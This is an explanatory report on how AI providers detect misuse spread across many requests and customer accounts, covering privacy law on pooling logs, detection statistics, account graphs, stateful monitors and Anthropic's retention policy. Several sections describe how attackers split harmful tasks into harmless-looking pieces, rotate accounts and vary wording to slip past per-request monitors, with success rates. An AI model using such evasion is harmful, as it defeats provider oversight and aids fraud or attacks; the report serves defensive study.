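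A provider can also take on the controller's role with the customer's agreement. In 2022 the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, published guidance on suppliers that want to reuse a client's data for their own purposes. The CNIL expects the client to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one and to give permission in writing. A general permission for any future use is not enough. Some lawyers prefer this route for abuse detection because the provider decides what counts as abuse. Others consider security part of the service the customer buys, and therefore the processor's job.

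### The American rules

In American law, it matters more whether content leaves the company. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications generally may not disclose the contents to others. One exception allows disclosure necessary to run the service or protect the provider's "rights or property". The Act also lets a provider look at communications stored on its own systems, so it does little to stop a provider from matching Quillmark's logs against Deskhand's within the company. A separate wiretapping law applies to scanning live traffic, with its own exceptions for consent and for protecting the provider.

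The exception matters more when providers share data with each other. It covers the provider's *own* rights and property, and lawyers may disagree about whether that includes sending a gang's prompts to a competitor whose model the gang might try next. Account records are easier to share because the Act lets a provider give records without content, such as network addresses, to anyone outside government, although the provider's contracts and other privacy laws may still prevent it.

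Courts also haven't settled whether the Act covers AI providers. Part of it doesn't apply to a company that may access customers' content for purposes other than storing or processing it for them. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they also use people's content for their own business purposes, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. If that reasoning holds, an AI provider that studies prompts for its own purposes might fall outside the Act too.

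The clauses against combining data in the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements follow California's Consumer Privacy Act. With some exceptions, the act bars a supplier that handles personal information for one business from merging it with information from another. State regulations let suppliers use the information to investigate security incidents and to protect against fraudulent or illegal activity. It is less clear whether suppliers may search two businesses' records for fraud against someone else.

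HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has an unusually explicit rule on pooling data. A hospital must sign a business associate agreement with a supplier that handles identifiable patient information. The supplier may combine information from several hospitals or insurers, which the regulations call "data aggregation", only for analyses that relate to those organisations' own health care operations. These operations include detecting fraud and abuse, so a search for false insurance claims might qualify. A search for invoice scams across hospitals and software companies would be much harder to justify. A supplier may also use patient information for its own "proper management and administration", and lawyers could argue about whether that includes keeping criminals off the service.

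A provider may still keep logs under an agreement covering health data. Anthropic offers its HIPAA arrangement as an alternative to zero data retention and may retain data under it, with encryption, access controls and audit records. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its health care addendum send patient information on eligible features even under Safety Retention. In both cases the provider may lawfully hold the text and still have no right to compare it with another customer's.

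### Comparing a bank's prompts with a retailer's

Suppose a European bank and a retailer both buy model access directly from the same provider. The bank uses it to summarise complaints, and the retailer uses it to answer questions about refunds. A gang writes to both companies under different names, with the same story about a stolen card and a missing parcel. The provider wants to turn every prompt into an embedding and flag any two prompts, one from each company, whose embeddings are close together.

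Creating the embeddings to look for abuse within the bank's own traffic is a security use, which Anthropic's agreement covers fairly clearly. Whether OpenAI's addendum covers it depends on what the wider services agreement includes. Keeping the embeddings is harder to justify if the bank has ZDR. John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could often rebuild a short text word for word from its embedding alone. OpenAI's description of derived metadata doesn't mention embeddings, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether they count as metadata. A cautious provider would treat them as content.

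The embeddings are probably personal data as well, because a complaint usually concerns an identifiable person and the provider may hold the original text or a user label alongside them. Removing the labels might change their legal status. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data without direct identifiers isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it, because its status depends on whether the holder could reasonably identify the person. A provider that can rebuild the text would struggle to rely on this ruling. How far the ruling protects a provider that has deleted the text, the labels and any means of rebuilding them is open to dispute.

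Next, the provider has to decide whether measuring the distance between two embeddings counts as combining them. No court or regulator appears to have settled this. It arguably does count, because the search result depends on both customers' data. But clauses against combining data could also be read as meant to stop suppliers from building fuller profiles of individuals, and a low similarity score adds nothing to anyone's record. Even on that reading, a high score links two people's records, and the provider runs the search to find high scores.

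The provider needs a lawful way under the GDPR to compare the bank's data. The bank and the retailer could each instruct it to make the comparison, with fraud prevention as their legitimate interest. If they planned the search together, they might become joint controllers and would have to agree who answers to the people affected. Or the provider could act as a controller itself, with both customers' written permission and its own legal basis. Both options are limited by Recital 47, which refers to processing "strictly necessary" for preventing fraud. The bank's regulator could ask why the provider embedded every complaint when a shared network address might have revealed the same gang.

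Metadata is sometimes enough to link accounts, as it was with DeepSeek's. A provider would have a stronger case if it started with metadata, embedded only the traffic that looked suspicious from its metadata, and quickly deleted everything that didn't match.

A provider would face fewer obstacles comparing data from an American bank and an American retailer. The Stored Communications Act barely affects a comparison inside one company. California's rules on combining personal information would apply to much of the retailer's data but less of the bank's, because federal financial privacy law governs a lot of the bank's data. If the retailer also ran a pharmacy, the provider would have to leave identifiable patient information out of the comparison unless one of HIPAA's narrow exceptions applied.

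On standard terms alone, the legal case for comparing data looks weakest for a European bank with zero data retention (ZDR), which has refused storage and given no specific instruction to pool its data. The case looks much stronger if both the bank and the retailer have signed a clause that names other customers' data, limits the search to fraud and sets a deletion date. Even then, a match wouldn't entitle the provider to show the bank what the retailer's customer wrote. The provider could warn each company about its own traffic, but the bank would learn only part of the reason a complaint looked suspicious.

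## Why can checking each request separately miss a distributed attack?

OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction individually, but the purpose of many requests isn't clear from the request alone. Recognising some misuse therefore requires comparing customers' data, which the provider needs permission to do.

In a press briefing reported by Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. IT administrators ask all these questions, and so would somebody planning to break in. Together, the questions justify a closer look, but they don't prove an attack, because the company's own security staff might have asked them.

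Sometimes misuse is visible only in the number of requests. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. One click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a deadly case in which a man asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona before he blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Anthropic has also seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer it belonged to, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic was defending its decision to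 keep more customer data, so it had a reason to stress such cases.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score. Honest requests vary in their scores, typically by about σ (sigma), the standard deviation. Requests that belong to an attack score higher by a small amount δ (delta) on average. If δ is 0.3σ, a single score is almost useless for telling whether a request belongs to an attack, because the scores of honest requests routinely differ from one another by much more than that.

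Now add up the scores of n requests from the same attack. The total rises by n × δ. The random variation grows more slowly, because high and low scores partly cancel out. If the variation in each score is independent of the others, the variation in the total is only σ√n. Dividing the rise by the variation gives the strength of the pooled evidence:

δn / (σ√n) = δ√n / σ

If the attacker divides n requests evenly among k accounts and the provider judges each account separately, the strength of the evidence per account falls to δ√(n/k) / σ, because each account supplies only n/k requests. With δ/σ = 0.3 and 100 requests, the pooled evidence has a strength of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. If 25 accounts make four requests each, the strength per account is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

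The table shows what happens if the provider sets an alarm at 3.0 and the variation follows the usual bell curve. About 0.13 percent of honest accounts would then trigger the alarm by chance.

| Accounts | Requests per account | Strength per account | Chance that a given account triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 25 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 25 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3% |

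With 25 accounts, there is still roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of them triggers the alarm. But an investigator who opened that account would find four ordinary-looking requests and might well clear it. An attacker who wants to make twice as many requests needs twice as many accounts to keep each one at 0.6. This may be part of the reason resellers with thousands of accounts find buyers.

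The formula overstates the benefit of pooling, partly because it assumes that scores are independent, which they rarely are. Every request from an invoicing product, for example, may score a little high for the same innocent reason, and pooling doesn't cancel out shared errors. If every pair of scores has a correlation of just 0.05, the strength of the 100 pooled requests drops from 3.0 to about 1.2.

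The provider also has to know which 100 requests to add up. Mixing in 300 legitimate requests halves the strength to 1.5. Mixing in 9,900 reduces it to 0.3, which is no better than checking a single request. So a provider can't solve the problem by adding up all its traffic.

A total score also doesn't reflect what the requests are about. If each of the invoice gang's five requests scores exactly like an honest one, δ is zero and adding up the scores doesn't help detect the gang. A detector would have to compare the text of the requests instead.

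### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 10 of them abusive, and its detector catches 90 percent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones. It will find 9 abusive accounts and flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms because the target is rare.

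Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag an abusive account as an honest one (90 percent against 0.1 percent). But there are about 100,000 honest accounts for each abusive one, so the odds that a flagged account is abusive are about 900 to 100,000, or 9 to 1,000. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls it a classical fallacy to infer from a tiny false-alarm rate that a flagged person is probably guilty. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine in every million honest accounts, instead of the current 1,000.

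Real detectors have this problem too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems that look for AI agents acting on an attacker's instructions. One had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. When tuned to catch about 80 percent of attacks, this detector raised 12 false alarms for every true one if attacks made up 2 percent of traffic. At 0.1 percent, it would raise about 250. It flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 percent of a deliberately difficult set of harmless ones. On a provider's platform, the difficult cases would probably include security staff and researchers, whose honest work looks most like an attack.

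Researchers often test detectors under easier conditions than these. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict a model's unethical actions, adjusts its results for how rare malicious cases are. But it assumes that 8 percent of cases are malicious, 8,000 times the rate in the example of a million accounts.

Pooling can make false alarms easier to rule out. If the nine abusive accounts share a payment card, they will stand out from 1,000 unrelated honest ones. But comparing accounts can also produce new false alarms. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a billion would connect about 500 pairs. The provider could avoid almost all these coincidences by comparing only the accounts it has already flagged. But it would then miss most of an attack spread over 25 accounts, because few of those accounts would trigger the first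 alarm.

### A benchmark for hidden misuse

In 2025, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built one of the first tests of how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task and how well a defender can detect this. They first released it as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. The test assumes that the attacker has a weak model with no safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests.

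The benchmark defines misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model could already do a task, the strong model gave no uplift on it, even if its safeguards failed badly. Detectability is how well a detector can tell the attacker's requests, or the attacker's whole history, from harmless requests or histories.

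To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that were too hard for weak models and that safe models would refuse. They had a model rewrite existing multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the questions whose answers several capable models agreed on, then narrowed those to the ones Claude refused, and finally to the ones weak models usually got wrong. About 1 percent remained, including 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The researchers relied on agreement between models instead of expert review, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. They release the questions only under controlled access.

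Splitting helped most against the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, but the attacker reached 51 percent by asking it for separate pieces. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3 and 46 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which refused far less, rose only from 78 to 81 percent. The gains for the stricter models overstate the uplift, because the weak model would get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

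The split requests were also hard to detect. Llama Guard, a small open classifier from Meta, did little better than guessing on single requests from split tasks, with an AUC of 0.60. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing, its AUC was 0.71. After the researchers trained it on examples of the attacks it would face, its AUC rose to 0.76 on split tasks and 0.89 on jailbreaks. The harmless requests in this test were pieces of other questions about hazardous subjects, so they were harder to distinguish from the harmful ones than everyday traffic would be.

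The researchers then let the detector look at a user's history. A simple version read only the latest requests, fewer than 100. It worked when about half were harmful, but when harmless requests greatly outnumbered harmful ones, it no longer read the older evidence. Their stateful detector scores every request, keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones out of as many as 400, and gives them to a model that decides whether the user is harmful. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard made that decision, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but better at recognizing how several fitted together.

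These results support keeping a history, but the detector was far from reliable. False alarms rose considerably when the attacker's harmful requests made up a small part of the traffic. The test also assumes that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate between accounts, but argue that opening new ones costs money and may leave traces.

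### What later tests changed

By October 2026, monitors that read one message at a time were doing much better. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested them on tool-using agents, including on about 580 harmful tasks that a user had split into harmless-looking steps. With false alarms capped at 10 percent of harmless transcripts, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of the split tasks, while one given the whole conversation caught 96 percent.

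These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because the earlier test gave detectors only the user's requests, while an agent's messages also show what it is doing, such as drafting a fake login email. One AI model wrote nearly all of the agents' messages and tool outputs, and real attackers may be less predictable. A 10 percent false-alarm rate would also be too high for a provider with a million honest accounts, since it would flag 100,000 of them. Still, the test suggests that single-message checks miss fewer split tasks than the 2025 results implied, and that reading the whole conversation catches most of the rest.

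Monitors still often raise alarms at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attacker's goal was complete. On split tasks, even the best monitor did this only half the time. Most of the other monitors' mistakes were early alarms, often over preparations that did no direct harm. Many monitors also flagged between 28 and 48 percent of conversations in which the agent had refused the first harmful step, so they would have prompted investigations of attacks that the model had already stopped.

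Checking each request separately can miss an attack whose evidence is spread across accounts. When Brown and colleagues split hacking tasks over several accounts in 2026, a monitor reading one transcript at a time caught them only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks. A monitor that combined evidence across accounts recovered some of the lost detection. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that combining evidence has limits if the provider can't tell which requests belong together.

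### When one request is enough

Checking each request separately works well when some step of the attack can't be disguised. The grant application that exposed the virus-research platform was alarming by itself, and so were Storm-2139's images. In the formula, a single request that raises the risk score by five times σ gives the provider strong evidence without being combined with others.

Checking each request separately is also the better defence when one answer could do serious harm. A provider that waited for a pattern might already have given dangerous instructions by the time it found one. Blocking the answer is useful even if the provider never learns who asked or how many other accounts they have. None of the invoice gang's requests is that dangerous on its own, and blocking one polite reminder would barely delay the fraud.

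### Could better classifiers replace pooling?

Some of the failures described above came from weak classifiers, so a provider might do better to improve its classifiers than to collect more data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how well checking a single exchange can work. The original system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but it judged prompts and outputs separately, so attackers could hide the connection between them. The new version reads both together. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, 87 percent fewer than the original. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different forbidden questions.

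This is strong evidence that a provider can protect particular dangerous knowledge without comparing customers, which weakens the case for pooling their data when an attack requires that knowledge. But the testers were trying to obtain forbidden answers, and a fraud or break-in may not require any.

By the same formula, to get back to a strength of 3.0 on each of 25 accounts, a classifier would have to separate harmful requests from honest ones five times as well, raising δ/σ from 0.3 to 1.5. In general, the required improvement equals the square root of the number of accounts. If the attacker responded by using 100 accounts, the provider would have to double δ/σ from 1.5 to 3.0.

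Stricter refusals have a similar problem. GPT-5 refused nearly all of the 2025 benchmark's full questions but answered 48 percent of the pieces. Refusing more of the pieces would risk blocking honest students and researchers, who ask similar things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's original system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of ordinary chemistry questions but 26 percent of very advanced ones.

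Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the mistakes come from a lack of skill and should become rarer as models improve. But even a skilled classifier can't use facts that the text doesn't contain, and the gang's reminder may match an honest bookkeeper's word for word.

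## How does a detector connect activity from different accounts?

Even if contracts and privacy law allowed a provider to read and compare every customer's logs, it would still have to work out which of several million accounts belong together. It can look for details that accounts share, such as a payment card, or for similarities in what people ask the model to do. Platforms that look for fake accounts already use both. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) lists lasting identities, graphs, metadata, content and timing among their usual evidence.

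### Shared cards, devices and timing

The standard tool for metadata is an account graph, a network whose points are accounts, payment cards, devices and network addresses. The provider draws a line from each account to every card, device and address it has used. Suppose accounts A and B paid with the same card, and B and C logged in from the same laptop. A program that follows the lines from A reaches C through B, even though A and C share no card, device or address. If A turns out to be used for a scam, the provider can then examine B and C.

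Some shared items are weak evidence that two accounts are connected. If 5,000 students share a university's network address, the graph would group all of them with a fraudster who once used the library. Detectors therefore give rare items more weight. One common weight is the natural logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of accounts on the platform and n is the number that share the item. With a million accounts, a card shared by three accounts gets a weight of about 12.7, and the university's address gets about 5.3. A provider that requires a total weight of 10 would link two accounts that share the card, but not two that share only the address.

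Timing can link accounts that share no card or address. The provider counts each account's requests minute by minute, subtracts the usual daily rhythm, since most offices start at about nine, and compares what is left. Two accounts that both stop at 3:12 a.m. and resume at 3:40 probably depend on the same program. A ban can also reveal a link, because a fall in traffic from one group of accounts that matches a rise in another suggests a common operator. Alibaba's operators ran one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts through home internet addresses, throwaway emails and virtual payment cards, which leave few shared details for an account graph to connect. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to another one.

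Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested a method in which the provider slows down a suspected group of accounts at random times and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time. The slowdowns also worsen service for any honest account in the group.

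An account graph can't connect the invoice gang's requests because the accounts belong to Quillmark and Deskhand, which share no payment cards or servers. The provider has to compare the text of the requests instead.

### Similar text

The simplest comparison detects near-copies. A program splits each text into shingles, here every run of three consecutive words, and divides the number of shingles the two texts share by the number of distinct shingles across both. "Please pay the overdue invoice by Friday" and the same sentence ending in "Monday" share four of six shingles, a similarity of 0.67. A paraphrase such as "Kindly settle your outstanding bill this week" shares no shingles with either sentence, and a Polish translation wouldn't either.

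Embeddings can match texts that have the same meaning in different words. A clustering program then sorts the embeddings into groups. The popular k-means method needs the number of groups in advance and puts every text in the nearest one. Density-based methods group texts that have enough close neighbours and leave out the rest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of instructions that attackers plant in material for AI systems to read, used a density-based method because prompts with the same aim often had very different wording.

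Embeddings would be poor at detecting the invoice gang, though, because its reminders mean the same as thousands of honest ones and one supplier's name barely changes an embedding. An index of rare names, bank account numbers and web links would work better, because it would show that the made-up supplier appears in only five requests, across two customers.

A provider can also reduce the number of comparisons by starting with requests that the model has refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats many near-copies of refused prompts as a strong sign that somebody is working on a jailbreak. This wouldn't help with the gang, because nothing in its requests warrants a refusal.

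Some detectors compare whole batches of requests instead of matching individual texts. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) measure how much the mix of embeddings in a batch of 1,500 requests differs from that in past harmless traffic. Their measure adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets, so it is close to zero when the two have the same mix. The detector raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of harmless batches. It caught 59 percent of batches in which 5 percent of the requests came from someone copying the model, and 93.7 percent when the share was 10 percent. It works without knowing who sent each request, so it can't identify the accounts involved.

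That false-alarm rate did not hold in a harder test. Khilar ran the same method on real chat logs, with an alarm threshold based on earlier weeks, and it raised false alarms 11.6 percent of the time against a target of 1 percent. People's interests change from week to week, so honest users' traffic drifts from the earlier traffic used to set the threshold.

Khilar built a detector that looks for a group of accounts whose requests depart from normal in the same direction, and tested it on 17 weeks of logs not used to design it. In 86 to 100 percent of those weeks, versions of the detector caught 50 planted accounts that were asking questions from a mathematics dataset, with about 2 percent false alarms. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none in earlier weeks. But the planted accounts made up at least a tenth of the accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5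 percent or less, no version both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05 percent.

The results were much better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. When it knew 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, comparing requests identified 96 to 100 percent of the campaign's accounts in total, although this test assumed that the provider knew how many to look for. A provider could find the first few accounts through a shared payment card, then use their prompts to find the rest.

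### A monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive

Sorting a month of logs can expose a campaign after it has finished. To stop one in progress, a provider has to compare each new request with other people's earlier ones before it answers. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a system that does this in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, which is a small language model, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
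2. The system embeds the conversation and compares it with the centre of each existing group. If no centre is close enough, it starts a new group. Otherwise it adds the conversation to the nearest group and moves the centre slightly.
3. It escalates the request if its own score is high, though not high enough for outright refusal. It also escalates if the group has built up enough evidence from other sessions, which it judges by adding up the group's highest scores. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review.
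4. A language model reads a file of the group's most suspicious excerpts, each with its score and session number, and decides whether to allow the request. Its instructions give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and tell it not to refuse people merely for mentioning software flaws or security tests.

The evidence formula works only if the provider knows which scores to add together, and grouping conversations by topic gives the provider a way to choose them. Grouping also saves time. If 27,000 past conversations fall into 500 groups, the system compares a new request with 500 groups instead of 27,000 conversations.

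Brown and colleagues tested the system on 50 hacking tasks from exercises for security specialists. A weaker AI model supervised each attack and gave small, innocent-sounding jobs to copies of GPT-5.2, none of which received the whole task. The supervisor solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37 to 40 percent with this help. The researchers hid the attacks among records of AI agents writing code and using websites, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They compared the system with the ordinary monitor from step 1 alone, and counted an attack as caught if that monitor refused any of its requests.

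| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At the same detection rate, the stateful monitor refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations. It also stopped attacks sooner. Among the slowest detections, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before the first refusal, compared with 37 under an ordinary monitor that caught 68 percent of attacks. These figures count every harmful step of a missed attack, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

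The false alarms would still be a serious problem for a provider. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 1.47 percent means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. The harmless records also probably included few security professionals, who would set off more false alarms. Refusing one request doesn't necessarily end a campaign that has dozens of other accounts.

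Brown and colleagues report how much delay and computation their system adds, but not its financial cost. About 99 percent of requests took roughly as long as under the ordinary monitor, because the system rarely called the second language model. The system's memory use grew in proportion to the number of groups.

Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several neighbouring groups, so the researchers made the system check related groups together. Old, ambiguous examples also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and ranked the remaining evidence. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who switched accounts kept reusing variants of the same trick, and each attempt made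 the next easier to recognise.

### Clio, which hides the conversations from its users

The stateful monitor shows excerpts from several people's conversations to a language model, and an investigator would probably want to read them too. Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to find patterns in usage without showing staff any conversations. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wanted and what language they used, leaving out private details. Clio embeds the answers to one question, groups them with k-means, and has Claude write a title and summary for each group from a sample of its answers.

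Two further checks protect privacy. Clio first drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. Claude then scores the remaining summaries from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent of the originals contained private information, as did 1.5 percent of the individual summaries and none of the final group summaries. Differential privacy, which adds noise to published results, would give a mathematical guarantee that a test on one sample can't, but Anthropic found it hard to apply to written descriptions.

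To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it scored 84 percent, partly because Claude was reluctant to write convincing examples. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. These tests don't measure how many coordinated groups Clio would find or miss.

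In late September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of automated accounts that were producing search engine spam with similarly structured prompts. Many of the accounts had asked for search keywords on the same topic, but no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also grouped accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role play, and led investigators to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. According to Anthropic, a simple search for matching text would have failed in several of these cases.

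The version of Clio that found these accounts lacked some of the privacy protections. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the final privacy check and the minimum group sizes, since a minimum of 50 accounts would hide the 29 accounts behind the fake news from Bangladesh. A small number of authorised staff can also trace results back to accounts. Safety runs include some API traffic but leave out certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero data retention. Staff review suspicious groups before banning anyone.

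Anthropic has since developed the research version under the name Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about 250,000 conversations each, using only summaries. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic also warns that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst". If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none, so an investigator who searches for abuse this way could find it where there is none.

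Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had built enforcement tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, as well as classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" to recognise model copying. It has not published detection or false-alarm rates for them.

### Thousands of honest users with the same prompt

Suppose Quillmark's system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, is 1,200 words long, and its users typically add 40 words. One user asks for a wedding speech and another for help chasing a late payment. Their full requests share about 1,200 shingles and differ in about 80, a similarity of 94 percent. A detector that compared full requests would report thousands of Quillmark users as a single campaign.

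This mistake is easy to correct because API requests usually carry the system prompt in a separate field, which the provider can remove to compare only what the users wrote. The wedding speech and the late payment then have almost nothing in common. All the requests also use Quillmark's key, which explains why they begin alike.

Shared prompts are harder to interpret when the users have separate accounts. Thousands of programmers may install the same free coding tool and connect it to their own accounts, and the tool sends an identical system prompt from each one. The Imperial College team found this effect in Anthropic's summaries, where one description included so much of a tool's own text that they could link it to a popular open-source project. Traffic from such a tool at first looks like Alibaba's copying campaign, which added one fixed prompt to requests from more than 3,500 accounts.

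The provider can look up where the shared text comes from. A popular tool's prompt is often in its public code, whereas Anthropic found that Alibaba's prompt forced Claude to write out its reasoning in a form that suited training. Account activity also helps distinguish a popular tool from a campaign. Programmers using the tool will work on thousands of unrelated projects, choose their own hours and pay with their own cards. A campaign is more likely to work through one narrow kind of task, start and stop its accounts together, and share payment details or a proxy network.

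Some honest groups fail all of these checks. A company that tests a model on a published set of mathematics problems may run ten accounts at once, all billed to one card, with nearly identical prompts. In Khilar's study, test runs like this set off one detector in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as real copying did. A homework deadline can also send hundreds of students to the same problem in one evening.

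Khilar proves that no analysis of the requests alone can solve this problem. Suppose an honest group whose requests follow exactly the same pattern as a campaign's appears in a fraction π of the weeks without a campaign. A detector that catches the campaign with probability p will also flag the honest group with probability p, so it raises false alarms in at least π × p of those weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of those weeks, p can't be higher than α/π. For example, if an honest lookalike appears one week in five and the limit is 1 percent, the detector can catch at most 5 percent of such campaigns.

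Evidence from outside the requests can help distinguish the two cases. The testing company probably has a real address, a long billing history and an employee who will answer an email. Khilar advises providers to treat an alarm as a reason for human review, and here asking the customer may be the quickest way to settle the matter.

### What each method needs

The table lists the records each method depends on. "History" means records of earlier activity, and "account labels" means a way to tell which requests came from the same account.

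| Method | Content | History | Account labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account graph | No | Yes, of cards, devices and addresses | Yes |
| Timing comparison | No | Yes, of request times | Yes |
| Near-copies and rare names | Yes, or shingles made from it | Yes | Only to show that matches come from different accounts |
| Batch comparison (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, of harmless traffic | No |
| Group comparison (Khilar) | Yes | Yes, several weeks | Yes |
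| Stateful monitor (Brown and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, including suspicious excerpts | Session labels |
| Clio | Yes | Yes, a stored sample | To count accounts and to act against them |

If a provider discards content, only the account graph and the timing comparison still work fully. The provider could keep embeddings or shingles instead of the text, but the stateful monitor's final judge needs readable excerpts. If it keeps no history at all, every method in the table fails because there is nothing to compare a new request with.

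Methods that compare text rely less on stable identifiers. The stateful monitor recognised attackers even after they changed accounts. But without account labels, a provider can't tell one person sending 500 similar requests from 500 people sending one each, and it doesn't know whom to block.

To find the invoice gang through its made-up supplier, the provider would have to keep the text of both companies' requests and search them together before it had any reason to suspect either company's users.

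## Why did Anthropic require 30 days of logs, and why did customers object?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring anyone using its most capable models, the newly released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to accept 30 days' storage of every prompt and output. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 went only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule also applies to later models of similar ability, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. By November, Anthropic listed six Covered Models, three versions each of Fable and Mythos.

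### Who the rule affected

The 30-day rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored consumer chats and kept ordinary API traffic for up to 30 days. It removed an exception that some businesses had negotiated, called zero data retention (ZDR). *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, warned the firm's clients that using the new models would void a ZDR agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out.

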